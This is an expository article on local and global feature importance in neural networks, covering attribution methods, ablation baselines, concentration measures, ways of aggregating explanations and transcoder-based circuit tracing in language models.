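# Global and local feature importance in neural networks, and whether depth concentrates reliance on the strongest signals

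## What it means for a feature to matter, in one decision and over a dataset

Feature importance measures how much a piece of information contributes to a trained model's output. A local explanation gives each feature's contribution to one output, for instance the parts of a photograph that led a classifier to the label "boat". Global importance gives each feature a single score for its influence over a whole dataset. Local and global importance can differ considerably for the same neural network, which complicates the open question of whether adding layers makes a network rely more on a few dominant features.

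### Layers, units and three kinds of feature

A neural network turns a list of numbers (pixel brightnesses, say, or a patient's test results) into an output, usually a score for each possible answer. It does this in steps called layers. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, write the whole network as a chain of functions,

$$f(x) = f_L \circ \cdots \circ f_1(x),$$

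where $f_1$ acts on the input $x$, each later function acts on the output of the one before it, and $L$ is the number of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers that reach it and then passes every sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Training consists of adjusting the weights until the outputs fit the data.

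One such sum, together with its nonlinear step, is a hidden unit, or neuron. The number it outputs for a given input is its activation. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, apply the same small set of weights at every position of the image, so each set produces a grid of numbers called a feature map. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) count each feature map as a single unit in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*.

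In this literature, "feature" can mean an input variable, such as one pixel or one blood test, the response of a hidden unit, or a property of the input that no single pixel carries, such as the background of an image. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) draws a similar distinction between raw inputs and the terms people understand, such as textures, parts and scenes. How concentrated a model's reliance appears depends on which meaning is used. A classifier that uses only the background relies on a single property, but that reliance is spread over thousands of pixels if each pixel counts as a feature.

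### Explaining one decision

Samek and colleagues illustrate a local explanation with a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. For one sample, the network predicted low strength. The explanation attributed this mostly to a low cement content and a below-average age, whose effects were partly offset by a high quantity of blast furnace slag. The score given to feature $i$ is called its attribution, written $\phi_i$.

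The cheapest way to get such scores is gradient times input:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The derivative is the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ changes slightly. In a linear model, a feature's coefficient times its value is exactly what that feature adds to the output, so *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls the gradient version, which multiplies the derivative by $x_i$, a reasonable starting point. This version assumes that the output is linear between zero and the actual input. It also assumes that zero means "absent", and *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) points out that users of the method adopt this reference point without stating it.

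The linearity assumption can fail even in a network with one input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input assigns zero importance to the only feature, even though that feature raised the output from 0 to 1.

Their own method, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

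$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the correct attribution of 1. The scores always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, computing the integral takes 20 to 300 evaluations of the network. The method assumes that the chosen baseline, usually a black picture for images, stands for absence and that the straight line is the right path.

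Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a widely used family of methods on them, called SHAP. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in the set $S$ are available, and let $d$ be the number of features. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

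where $N$ is the set of all features. The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the set $S$. The fraction weights these changes so that the total is the average over every order in which the features could arrive. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. Everyone else samples. Shapley values assume a rule for filling in absent features, since most networks cannot run on half an input. The common rule draws the missing values as if features were independent of one another. With features that always move together, this produces inputs that never occur in the data.

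These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. One example is a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole output to the first number because it is the smaller one all along the line from baseline to input. The Shapley calculation gives each number half the credit because the minimum stays at zero until both have changed from their baseline values to their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one method over the other is somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey make the same point about baselines, using the product $x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients split the credit equally when the baseline is (0, 0), but give all of it to $x_2$ when the baseline is (1, 0), because only $x_2$ changes. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions,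 which seems right. A claim that the network relied on a feature is therefore incomplete unless it names the baseline.

### Importance over a dataset

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define a feature's global importance as the predictive power it provides to the model. Write $f_S$ for the model's average prediction when it has only the features in $S$, and $\ell$ for the loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. The predictive power of the set is the reduction in expected loss compared with having no features at all:

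$$v_f(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\big],$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer. The obvious next step is to remove one feature at a time and record how much power disappears. This goes wrong with duplicates. If two useful features are perfectly correlated, removing either one costs nothing because the other supplies the same information, and both look unimportant. Covert and colleagues instead apply the Shapley formula to $v_f$, which gives such a pair equal credit. The resulting score equals the average, over the dataset, of local Shapley values for the loss, one of several ways to combine local explanations.

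Under their definition, a feature can earn a positive score even if the network ignores it, as long as it carries information about features the network does use. Predictive power therefore differs from reliance, which here means how much the output or accuracy changes when someone alters or removes the feature.

### Ablation, and what to put in the gap

For hidden units the usual test of reliance is ablation: hold a unit's activation at a fixed value for every input, run the network again and measure how much worse it does. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set out the two common replacement values. For a unit with activation $A(x)$,

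$$\text{zero ablation: } A(x) \to 0, \qquad \text{mean ablation: } A(x) \to \mathbb{E}[A(X)],$$

with the mean taken over a reference dataset. Both remove all information about the particular input. But performance can fall for a second reason. The substitute value may itself mislead the later layers, either by resembling the signal for some other input or by clashing with the rest of the network's activations. Li and Janson call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing, and only deletion reflects what the unit was contributing.

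To measure the second effect, they searched for the constant that does the least damage and compared it with the standard choices in GPT-2-small, an early language model, on a task of completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the loss under this best constant was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation. This suggests that most of the damage measured by zero ablation on this task comes from using zero as the replacement value.

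Mean ablation sometimes does more harm than zero ablation. In convolutional networks trained on small images, Morcos and colleagues found that setting feature maps to zero did significantly less harm than setting them to their average. Transformers, the design behind current language models, seem to behave differently. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives the usual explanation. All components of a transformer read from and write to one shared stream of numbers, so setting a value to zero can put later components in conditions that did not occur in training.

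The choice of replacement value sometimes hardly matters. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most associated with various points of grammar, once by setting them to zero and once by setting them to their means. The two sets of accuracy drops correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five of the seven language models, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the five models, the average activation is almost exactly zero, so the two ablations are nearly identical, while GPT-2's averages are often well away from zero. The large discrepancies Li and Janson found also come from a GPT-2 model, and may be smaller in other models.

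### Why a large activation need not mean large reliance

*Truly Sparse Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) warns that a unit's activation, or the product of its activation and the gradient, can be a misleading measure of its importance, and notes that many papers use one or the other.

A unit with a large output can still have little effect on the next layer, because that output is multiplied by the outgoing weight. A unit that outputs 100 adds only 0.1 to the next sum if its outgoing weight is 0.001, while a unit that outputs 1 with a weight of 5 adds fifty times as much. A large output can also be constant. If a unit with an ordinary weight outputs 100 for every input, it doesn't help the network tell inputs apart, and replacing its output with the average changes nothing. Replacing it with zero, however, could severely damage the network's performance, because the later weights were trained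 with that constant 100. The unit's measured importance therefore depends on the type of ablation.

Redundancy can also hide a feature's importance from tests that consider one input at a time. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs and levels off once that sum reaches 1. When both inputs equal 1, both gradients are zero, and setting either input to zero leaves the output unchanged. Each input therefore gets a score of zero, even though setting both to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.

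In the simplest kind of local explanation that Samek and colleagues describe, a feature scores high only if it differs from its reference value and the output is sensitive to it. Activation size is evidence of the first condition at most. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) ranks inputs by how strongly they activate a neuron and separately measures how the output changes when the neuron is set to zero. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) extend integrated gradients to hidden units. Their score, conductance, is the amount of attribution that flows through a unit, for one input or over a set of them.

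Weight size can also be a misleading measure of a neuron's importance. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) reports that in networks with barely enough neurons for their task, the size of a neuron's weights did not determine its contribution to performance. The correlation rose as the networks gained spare neurons, so weight size is unreliable for comparing importance between small and large networks.

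### Measures of concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few features account for most of the reliance. The simplest measure is the share held by the top $k$ features, which is the sum of the $k$ largest absolute scores divided by the sum of all absolute scores. This share is easy to interpret, but it depends on $k$.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of wealth, takes in the whole distribution. Convert the absolute scores into shares that sum to 1 and sort them from smallest, $p_{(1)}$, to largest, $p_{(d)}$. Then

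$$G = 1 - \frac{2}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} p_{(j)}\left(d - j + \tfrac12\right).$$

$G$ is 0 when all features have equal shares and $1 - 1/d$ when one feature has the entire total. It does not change if all scores double, which is one of the reasons *Causality as a unifying approach between activation and connectivity analysis* (2011) gives for choosing the index. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) tested common measures against six criteria and found that only the Gini coefficient met them all. The Hoyer measure meets all six only when the number of values is fixed, which makes it less suitable for comparing depths, since adding layers usually adds units.

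For the third measure, Morcos and colleagues ablate increasing numbers of units in random order and plot the remaining accuracy. The faster the curve falls, the more the network depends on the ablated units. It is harder to tell whether a steep fall indicates concentration, as a small example shows.

### Ten features, one per decision

A hypothetical network has ten input features and outputs their sum. A positive sum means "yes" and a negative sum means "no". In each case exactly one feature is non-zero, so the decision depends entirely on that feature. The non-zero feature is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and each of the ten is non-zero equally often.

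With a baseline of zero, all three attribution methods give the active feature the whole score and the other nine nothing. The top feature's share is therefore 100%, and the Gini coefficient is 0.9, the highest value possible with ten features. When the absolute scores are averaged over the dataset, each feature gets 10% and the Gini coefficient is 0. Ablation also ranks the features equally, because setting any one of them to zero turns a tenth of the decisions into random guesses and lowers accuracy by five percentage points. Something similar occurs in real networks. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that most units in the image classifiers it examined matter for a subset of classes rather than for all.

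The example sits between two simpler patterns.

| Pattern of reliance | Top feature's share in one decision | Top feature's share over the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| All ten features equally, every time | 10% | 10% |
| One feature, a different one each time | 100% | 10% |
| One feature, always the same | 100% | 100% |

Depth could concentrate a network's reliance on features locally, globally, both, or neither. Suppose a shallow network uses all ten features equally in every decision. If a deeper network uses only one feature per decision, but uses each of the ten equally often over the dataset, its reliance is more concentrated locally and the global ranking stays flat. If it uses the same feature every time, its reliance is more concentrated both locally and globally. The change is only global if the shallow network already used one feature per decision, varying from one decision to the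 next, and the deeper network always uses the same one.

The table has no row for reliance that is spread out in each decision but concentrated over the dataset, because averaging local shares cannot produce that pattern. In any single decision, the top global features have at most the combined share of that decision's own top features. A concentrated global ranking of this kind therefore implies concentrated decisions, but when the ranking is flat, decisions can be either concentrated or spread out.

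Randomly ablating features can produce the same average accuracy curve for a network that spreads its reliance evenly across features over the dataset and one that relies on a single feature. In the invented network, ablating $k$ of the ten features at random lowers average accuracy to $100 - 5k$ per cent. In a network that always uses feature 1, the same ablation has a $k/10$ chance of removing that feature and lowering accuracy to 50%, so the average is again $100 - 5k$ per cent. Ablating the most important feature first distinguishes the two, because accuracy drops to 95% in the invented network and to 50% in the other.

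### Two senses of depth

Writers use "depth" to mean either the number of layers in a network, here called network depth, or a layer's distance from the input, here called layer position.

Samek and colleagues describe "shattered" gradients in ReLU networks with many layers. The gradient can come to resemble noise, and in the worst case the number of places where it jumps grows exponentially with the number of layers. When they ran consecutive video frames of a weightlifter through VGG-16, an image classifier, the gradient for "barbell" changed much faster than the prediction did. This complicates any comparison of shallow and deep networks by gradient times input, because the explanation gets noisier as layers are added, whether or not the network's reliance has changed.

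Class selectivity is a unit's tendency to respond to one class far more than to the others. Morcos and colleagues report that it increases with depth, meaning that later layers of a network had more selective units than earlier layers of the same network. Their study cannot isolate the effect of adding layers, because its 11-layer and 50-layer networks were trained on different datasets. Selectivity is also not good evidence of reliance, because the same experiments found it a poor guide to which units the network needed.

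Four questions follow for any study that links depth to reliance on strong signals:

1. What is the signal: an input variable, a hidden unit's response, or a property such as the background?
2. How did the researchers measure reliance: by attribution (from what baseline), by ablation (with what replacement), or only by the size of activations?
3. Did they compare networks with different numbers of layers, or different layers of one network?
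4. Does the result describe single decisions or a whole dataset?

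## Turning many single explanations into one ranking

Explaining every decision in a dataset produces a table of attributions, with one row per decision and one column per feature. A global ranking requires reducing each column to one number, and the common ways of doing this can put the same features in opposite orders.

### Averages and what they hide

The plain average of a column fails for a network that outputs $f = x_1 x_2$, where each input is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The expected output is 0 whether neither input or only one is known, because an unknown input is equally likely to make the product positive or negative. Whichever feature is revealed second therefore gets credit for the whole output. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each feature a Shapley value of half the output, which is +0.5 when the inputs match and −0.5 when they differ. Over the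 dataset these values average to 0 for both features, although the output always depends on both.

Averaging absolute values instead gives each feature 0.5. This avoids the cancellation but loses the direction of each effect. It is now common practice in the sciences, according to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025).

Absolute averages have a different weakness, which is that they can rank a rare feature low even when its effect is large. Take $f = x_A + 20x_B$, where $x_A$ is always 1 and $x_B$ is 1 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of zero, A contributes 1 in every case and B contributes 20 in 1% of cases. The mean absolute score ranks A first, with 1 for A and 0.2 for B. The root mean square (square the contributions, average them, take the root) ranks B first, with $\sqrt{0.01 \times 20^2} = 2$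 for B and 1 for A. Both orders are valid, but the choice affects any measure of concentration. The top feature is A with 83% of the total under the mean absolute score, and B with 67% under the root mean square.

Horel, Mison and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations*, take the root mean square of gradients rather than of contributions:

$$R_j = \sqrt{\frac{g_{1j}^2 + g_{2j}^2 + \cdots + g_{nj}^2}{n}},$$

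where $g_{ij}$ is the derivative of the output with respect to feature $j$ at sample $i$, and $n$ is the number of samples. They then rescale the scores to sum to 100. (The mean squares inside the root are the diagonal of the average gradient outer product, a matrix that comes up again in the theory of why added layers let strong signals grow.) In the example above the gradients are 1 and 20 for every input, so B scores twenty times as high as A however rarely it occurs. The score also depends on units, since measuring an input in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies its gradient by a thousand.

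The calculation took half a second on 25,000 credit card customers with 23 features each. LIME, the comparison method, took six hours because it fits a separate simple linear model to the network's outputs around each input. The two methods produced rankings with similar top features. About ten features accounted for 90% of the total gradient score, and a smaller network trained on only those features had a test error of 18.47%, against 18.66% for the original. The task therefore did not require the other features, though the original network may still have relied on them.

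NormLIME, from Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2020), in *NormLime*, combines LIME's local models in a different way. Each local model uses a limited number of features, and NormLIME averages a feature's weights only over the set $E_i$ of local models that use it:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{|E_i|}\sum_{w \in E_i} \frac{|w_i|}{\sum_k |w_k|}\,|w_i|.$$

The fraction is feature $i$'s share of the weight in one local model. Cases where the feature is not used do not lower its score, so a feature that dominates one decision in a thousand can score as high as one that dominates every decision. This suits class-level explanations, where the average covers only inputs that the network assigned to one class.

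On handwritten digits, 83 survey participants gave NormLIME's class-level pictures 939 votes, against 438 for LIME and 283 for two gradient methods combined. The votes show that the pictures looked right to people, which is weak evidence about the network. Ahern and colleagues also removed the lowest-ranked features and retrained. When they removed 80% of the second convolutional layer's outputs, accuracy did not fall with NormLIME's ranking and fell by 0.3 percentage points with LIME's. On raw pixels, SHAP and LIME did better than NormLIME once 60% or more were removed. Ahern and colleagues point out that retraining tests how useful a feature is for prediction, rather than how much one trained network relies on it.

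### Rankings without local explanations

Permutation importance needs no attributions. The researcher shuffles one column of the data, reruns the same trained network and records how much the loss rises. Covert and colleagues' SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), described earlier, applies the Shapley formula to predictive power. Both methods compare predictions with the correct answers. A feature that pushes predictions strongly in the wrong direction has a large mean absolute attribution, but its SAGE score can be negative. Covert and colleagues used this to find corrupted data. When they shifted the month column of a bank's marketing records by one, the SAGE value for month fell sharply.

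They also checked whether the total score of a set of features predicts how well a new model does with only that set. Over several thousand sets, the correlation for SAGE was 0.994 on the bank data and 0.487 on handwritten digits. Permutation importance, a simpler method, did nearly as well, at 0.992 and 0.486. Dropping one feature at a time and retraining gave −0.454 on the digits, where removing any single pixel makes no noticeable difference.

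The table applies each summary to the two examples, assuming squared-error loss and a network whose outputs are all correct. For NormLIME, the contributions replace LIME's weights in the formula.

| Summary | Question it answers | $x_1x_2$: each feature | $x_A + 20x_B$: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean attribution | Which way does the feature push on balance? | 0 | 1, 0.2 |
| Mean absolute attribution | How large is its average contribution? | 0.5 | 1, 0.2 |
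| Root-mean-square attribution | How large is it if big contributions count extra? | 0.5 | 1, 2 |
| Root-mean-square gradient (unscaled) | How sensitive is the output to small changes? | 1 | 1, 20 |
| NormLIME | How much does it matter where it is used? | 0.25 | 0.99, 19 |
| Permutation importance | How much worse are predictions after shuffling? | 2 | 0, 7.9 |
| SAGE | How much predictive power does it supply? | 0.5 | 0, 4.0 |

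Feature A scores zero in the last two rows because its value never varies. Shuffling it changes nothing, and knowing its value doesn't help to predict anything.

### GAM: several explanations, each with its share

A single score per feature cannot distinguish a feature that matters a little in every decision from one that matters a lot in a few. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) address this in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* with global attribution mapping (GAM), which groups decisions and gives one explanation for each group, along with the number of decisions in that group.

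GAM first takes the absolute attributions for each decision and divides them by their total, so that they sum to 1. This discards the direction of each effect and the overall size of the attributions. GAM then treats each explanation as a weighted ranking and calculates a distance between every pair. Let $\pi(i)$ and $\sigma(i)$ be feature $i$'s ranks in two explanations, and $\pi_w(i)$ and $\sigma_w(i)$ its normalised scores. The weighted Kendall distance is

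$$\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[(\pi(i)-\pi(j))(\sigma(i)-\sigma(j))<0\big], \qquad w_i = \pi_w(i)\,\sigma_w(i).$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the two explanations rank features $i$ and $j$ in opposite orders, and 0 otherwise. The alternative is the weighted Spearman distance, $\sum_i \pi_w(i)\sigma_w(i)(\pi(i)-\sigma(i))^2$, which is faster to compute when there are many features.

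The third step is clustering by K-medoids. The algorithm picks $K$ explanations at random as centres and assigns every other explanation to the nearest one. It then replaces each centre with the group member that has the smallest total distance to the rest, and repeats. Each centre is the explanation of a real decision, whereas an average may not match any real explanation. The user chooses $K$ with help from the silhouette score, which measures how much closer explanations are to their own group than to other groups. GAM reports the centres and the group sizes.

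For $x_A + 20x_B$, GAM with two groups and the Spearman distance could show that A has all the importance in 99% of decisions and B has 95% of it in the remaining 1%. This resolves the disagreement between the two averages.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested GAM on simulated data with two features, A and B. Only A indicated the class in one part of the data and only B in the other, and the range of the values showed which part a sample came from. They trained a network with four hidden units to 99% accuracy, explained 2,000 test decisions with LIME, and used the silhouette score to select $K = 2$.

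| True share of samples where A is predictive | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 953 samples: A 0.93, B 0.07 | 1,047 samples: A 0.05, B 0.95 |
| 75% | 1,436 samples: A 0.94, B 0.06 | 564 samples: A 0.13, B 0.87 |

GAM recovered both the features and the proportions, putting 72% in the first group when the true share was 75%. Averaging the two explanations in the first row, weighted by group size, would give A 47% and B 53%, which matches almost none of the individual decisions.

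Real data have no known answer to check against. GAM found three groups among 1,000 decisions by a network that classified mushrooms as poisonous or not. With DeepLIFT, the attribution method of Shrikumar and colleagues, spore-print colour came first for 54% of the decisions and odour for the rest. The three groups shared on average eight of their top ten features, so a single ranking would have lost little. On the Iris flower data, three groups gave a silhouette score of 0.95 and matched the three species with one exception. The group explanations mostly agreed with a logistic classifier's weights, but for the species setosa, GAM gave petal length 3% of the importance while the classifier gave it the largest weight.

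The user studies had mixed results. In one, 55 online workers saw a GAM explanation of a credit model with unnamed features and identified the random noise features in 94% of cases. But when 55 credit modelling practitioners compared GAM with SP-LIME, an older method that selects a small, varied set of local explanations, they split about evenly between GAM, SP-LIME and no preference.

GAM's distances also have a flaw that matters for studying concentration. Both formulas multiply a feature's scores in the two explanations, so if one explanation gives all the importance to feature 1 and the other gives it all to feature 2, the distance is zero. GAM would treat these opposite explanations as identical and could not separate the decisions of the earlier ten-feature network, which uses exactly one feature each time. The simulated test avoided the problem because LIME gave the useless feature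 a small score. Even so, the Kendall distance between the explanations (0.93, 0.07) and (0.05, 0.95) is about 0.003, while the distance between (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), which disagree much less, is 0.058. The Kendall distance is also zero whenever two explanations rank the features in the same order, so a group can mix decisions split 99 to 1 with decisions split 51 to 49. Anyone measuring concentration should therefore calculate it from the individual decisions before grouping them.

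### Correlated features

Shapley-based scores split the credit between features that carry the same information, so reliance on one strong signal can look like moderate reliance on two weaker ones. Permutation importance can miss both features, as can removing them one at a time.

Covert and colleagues define SAGE so that missing features get values that fit the known ones, which means it can credit features the network ignores. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) treats this as a defect, because most features then get a non-zero score and the list of important ones becomes unmanageable. It examines corrected versions that avoid the problem under certain assumptions about the data and the loss. In practice, Covert and colleagues draw the missing values independently of the known ones because that is much easier. This version gives an ignored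 feature a score of zero, so it is better for measuring reliance, but it runs the network on unrealistic inputs.

SHAP can miss a feature completely because of those inputs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a function of two features whose data all lie on a ring. The output on the ring clearly depends on feature 1, yet feature 1's SHAP value is exactly 0 at every point of the ring. They produced this result by choosing the function's values off the ring, where SHAP still evaluates the function even though no data lie there. They had to design the function to behave this way, so it is unclear how often trained networks do.

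Their remedy is to shuffle every column independently before computing SHAP values, so that the average also covers the unrealistic combinations. For a function of $d$ features with outputs between 0 and 1, they prove that if a feature's mean absolute SHAP value on such data is at most $\varepsilon$, some function that ignores the feature differs from the original by less than $d^2\varepsilon$ in mean squared error. The guarantee is weak in practice, since with 23 features, guaranteeing an error below 0.01 requires a score below about 0.00002. Sarpong and Commey cite other researchers' counterexamples to warn more generally that the rules that define Shapley values do not by themselves make them suitable for choosing which features to keep.

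*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Through Variable Importance* (Ish-Horowicz, Udwin and colleagues, 2020) introduces a ranking designed for correlated inputs. It requires a network that yields a probability distribution over each feature's effect rather than a single estimate. A feature scores high if fixing its effect at zero would greatly change the distribution of the other features' effects. The paper also extends the score to groups of features, such as all the genetic variants in one gene. Scoring correlated features as a group seems the safest way to test whether a network relies on one dominant signal, because splitting that signal across several columns then doesn't dilute its score.

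### When attribution methods disagree

A global ranking depends on the assumptions of the local explanations behind it. When Ibrahim and colleagues replaced LIME with integrated gradients on their simulated data, the group that relied on A shrank to 610 of 2,000 decisions (31%), although the true share was 50% in one dataset and 75% in the other. This happened even though they had searched for a baseline that produced a neutral prediction. With DeepLIFT, the importances and group sizes varied greatly with the baseline.

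One response is to trust results that several methods agree on, though agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods share assumptions. On the mushroom data, the rankings from the three attribution methods shared an average of seven of their top ten features with the ranking from a separate tree-based model. Ibrahim and colleagues took this as support for the rankings.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared feature rankings with the effects of interventions in GPT-2 Small, using film reviews. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given input. They trained a small classifier to predict a review's sentiment from 116 of these features and ranked the features by SHAP, integrated gradients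 and gradient times input. The three rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. Next they increased each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The rankings correlated with the size of this change at only 0.28 for SHAP and integrated gradients and 0.20 for gradient times input, and no method significantly predicted its direction. The design may partly explain these weak results, because the attributions explain the small classifier while the interventions act on GPT-2.

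The more reliable reply is to intervene, as they did, and to report the baseline along with the ranking.

### Whether the summary still fits the single decisions

Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested whether averaging itself loses information. For 100 sentences, they compared how well each sentence's own SHAP scores and the global average predicted the effect of setting features to zero. Across all features, the local scores predicted the size of the effect better, with a correlation of 0.35 against −0.22 for the global average. But many globally important features were already zero in a given sentence, so removing them had no effect. Among active features, the global average did better, at 0.37 against 0.08. For direction, the global average was negatively correlated with the actual effect (−0.44), while the local scores were only weakly informative (0.09). An average may therefore rank active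 features by strength well enough and still mislead about which way they push, much as in the $x_1x_2$ example.

Other recent work considers faithfulness to the local explanations when building the summary. *ExplainReduce* (2025) reduces many local explanations to a small set and checks how accurately the set reproduces the model and how many cases it covers. On 12 datasets, it matched or beat the alternatives, including SP-LIME's selection method, except on one dataset where one alternative did slightly better. *L2GTX* (2026), a method for time series, defines the faithfulness of a global summary as the average fit of the local explanations selected for it. This score excludes decisions outside the selection, so it can be high even when the summary describes those decisions poorly.

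Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that exact SHAP values take polynomial time to compute for linear models and decision trees if each missing feature gets either a fixed baseline value or one drawn independently of the known features. This holds both for one decision and for the average over a dataset. For neural networks, the problem is NP-hard or comparably difficult even with a single fixed baseline, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Their global score averages the signed values, so it would be 0 for both features of $x_1x_2$. When estimating global scores by sampling, Covert and colleagues needed between 100 and 10,000 times fewer model evaluations with SAGE, which estimates the scores directly, than by averaging local explanations of the loss.

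For another kind of explanation, the global version is provably easier to compute than the local one. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study sets of features that are enough to keep a prediction the same, with at least a chosen probability, when the other features vary. A set is minimal if removing any feature would lower the probability below the chosen level. On a fixed dataset, finding a minimal set for a neural network takes polynomial time if the probability is averaged over all inputs, but is NP-hard for a single input.

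Knowing one more feature can make a single prediction less certain. Suppose a network answers "yes" if at least one of two inputs is 1, and each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the input (0, 1) the answer is "yes", which a random input would also produce 75% of the time. Fixing the first feature at 0 lowers this to 50%. Averaged over all four inputs, however, fixing the first feature raises the probability of matching the original answer from 62.5% to 75%. Bassan and colleagues prove that this average never falls when another feature joins the set. It is therefore enough to start with all the features and keep dropping the least useful one until the next removal would take the average below the threshold.

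A minimal global set can still describe some decisions badly. With a threshold of 90%, a set qualifies if it completely determines 80% of the predictions and leaves each of the other 20% with a 50% chance of changing. Bassan and colleagues show that the number of minimal sets can grow exponentially with the number of features, so a short list of sufficient features does not prove that the network relies on those features alone.

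## One prompt or all prompts: tracing features inside a language model

Most of the rankings above score a network's inputs. Researchers who study the features computed in a network's hidden layers must also choose between explaining one decision and summarising many, and they face a new problem because two internal features can have a strong connection that never affects an output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, worked on both issues. They traced how internal features combine to produce a single word, then looked for connections that hold for every prompt (the text a model receives).

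### Replacing a model's units with learned features

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are ordinary layers of hidden units that process the information at each token. Both add their results to the residual stream, the shared stream of numbers described earlier. A single MLP unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has units and spreads each one over many units.

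Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from a much larger set of features. With $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^\ell x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

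JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The encoder weights $W_{enc}$ determine what activates a feature, and the decoder weights $W_{dec}$ determine what the feature adds to the MLP output at its own layer and each later one. Training penalises reconstruction errors and active features, so few features are active at once.

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million, with 235 active. Their normalised reconstruction errors were about 11.5% and 21.7%, respectively. Replacing the 18-layer model's MLPs with the transcoder left the most likely next token unchanged in only half of the test cases, which excluded the easiest predictions.

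### Making effects linear for one prompt

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the reconstruction errors back as constants, so that every activation and output matches the original model exactly. They also freeze the attention patterns and the divisor in each normalisation step at their values on that prompt. Attention patterns are the weights that determine how much information each token receives from earlier ones, and the divisor rescales the residual stream according to its overall size.

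Suppose a feature has an activation of 4, an attention head passes on half of it, normalisation divides by 2, and the receiving feature multiplies the result by 3. The first feature's contribution is then $4 \times 0.5 \div 2 \times 3 = 3$. Doubling its activation doubles the contribution to 6 if the attention weight and the divisor stay fixed, but in the real model both could change.

The effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is then

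$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the derivative of the target's input with respect to it. This is gradient times input with a baseline of zero. It is exact here because the frozen model is linear between one feature and the next, up to the target's threshold.

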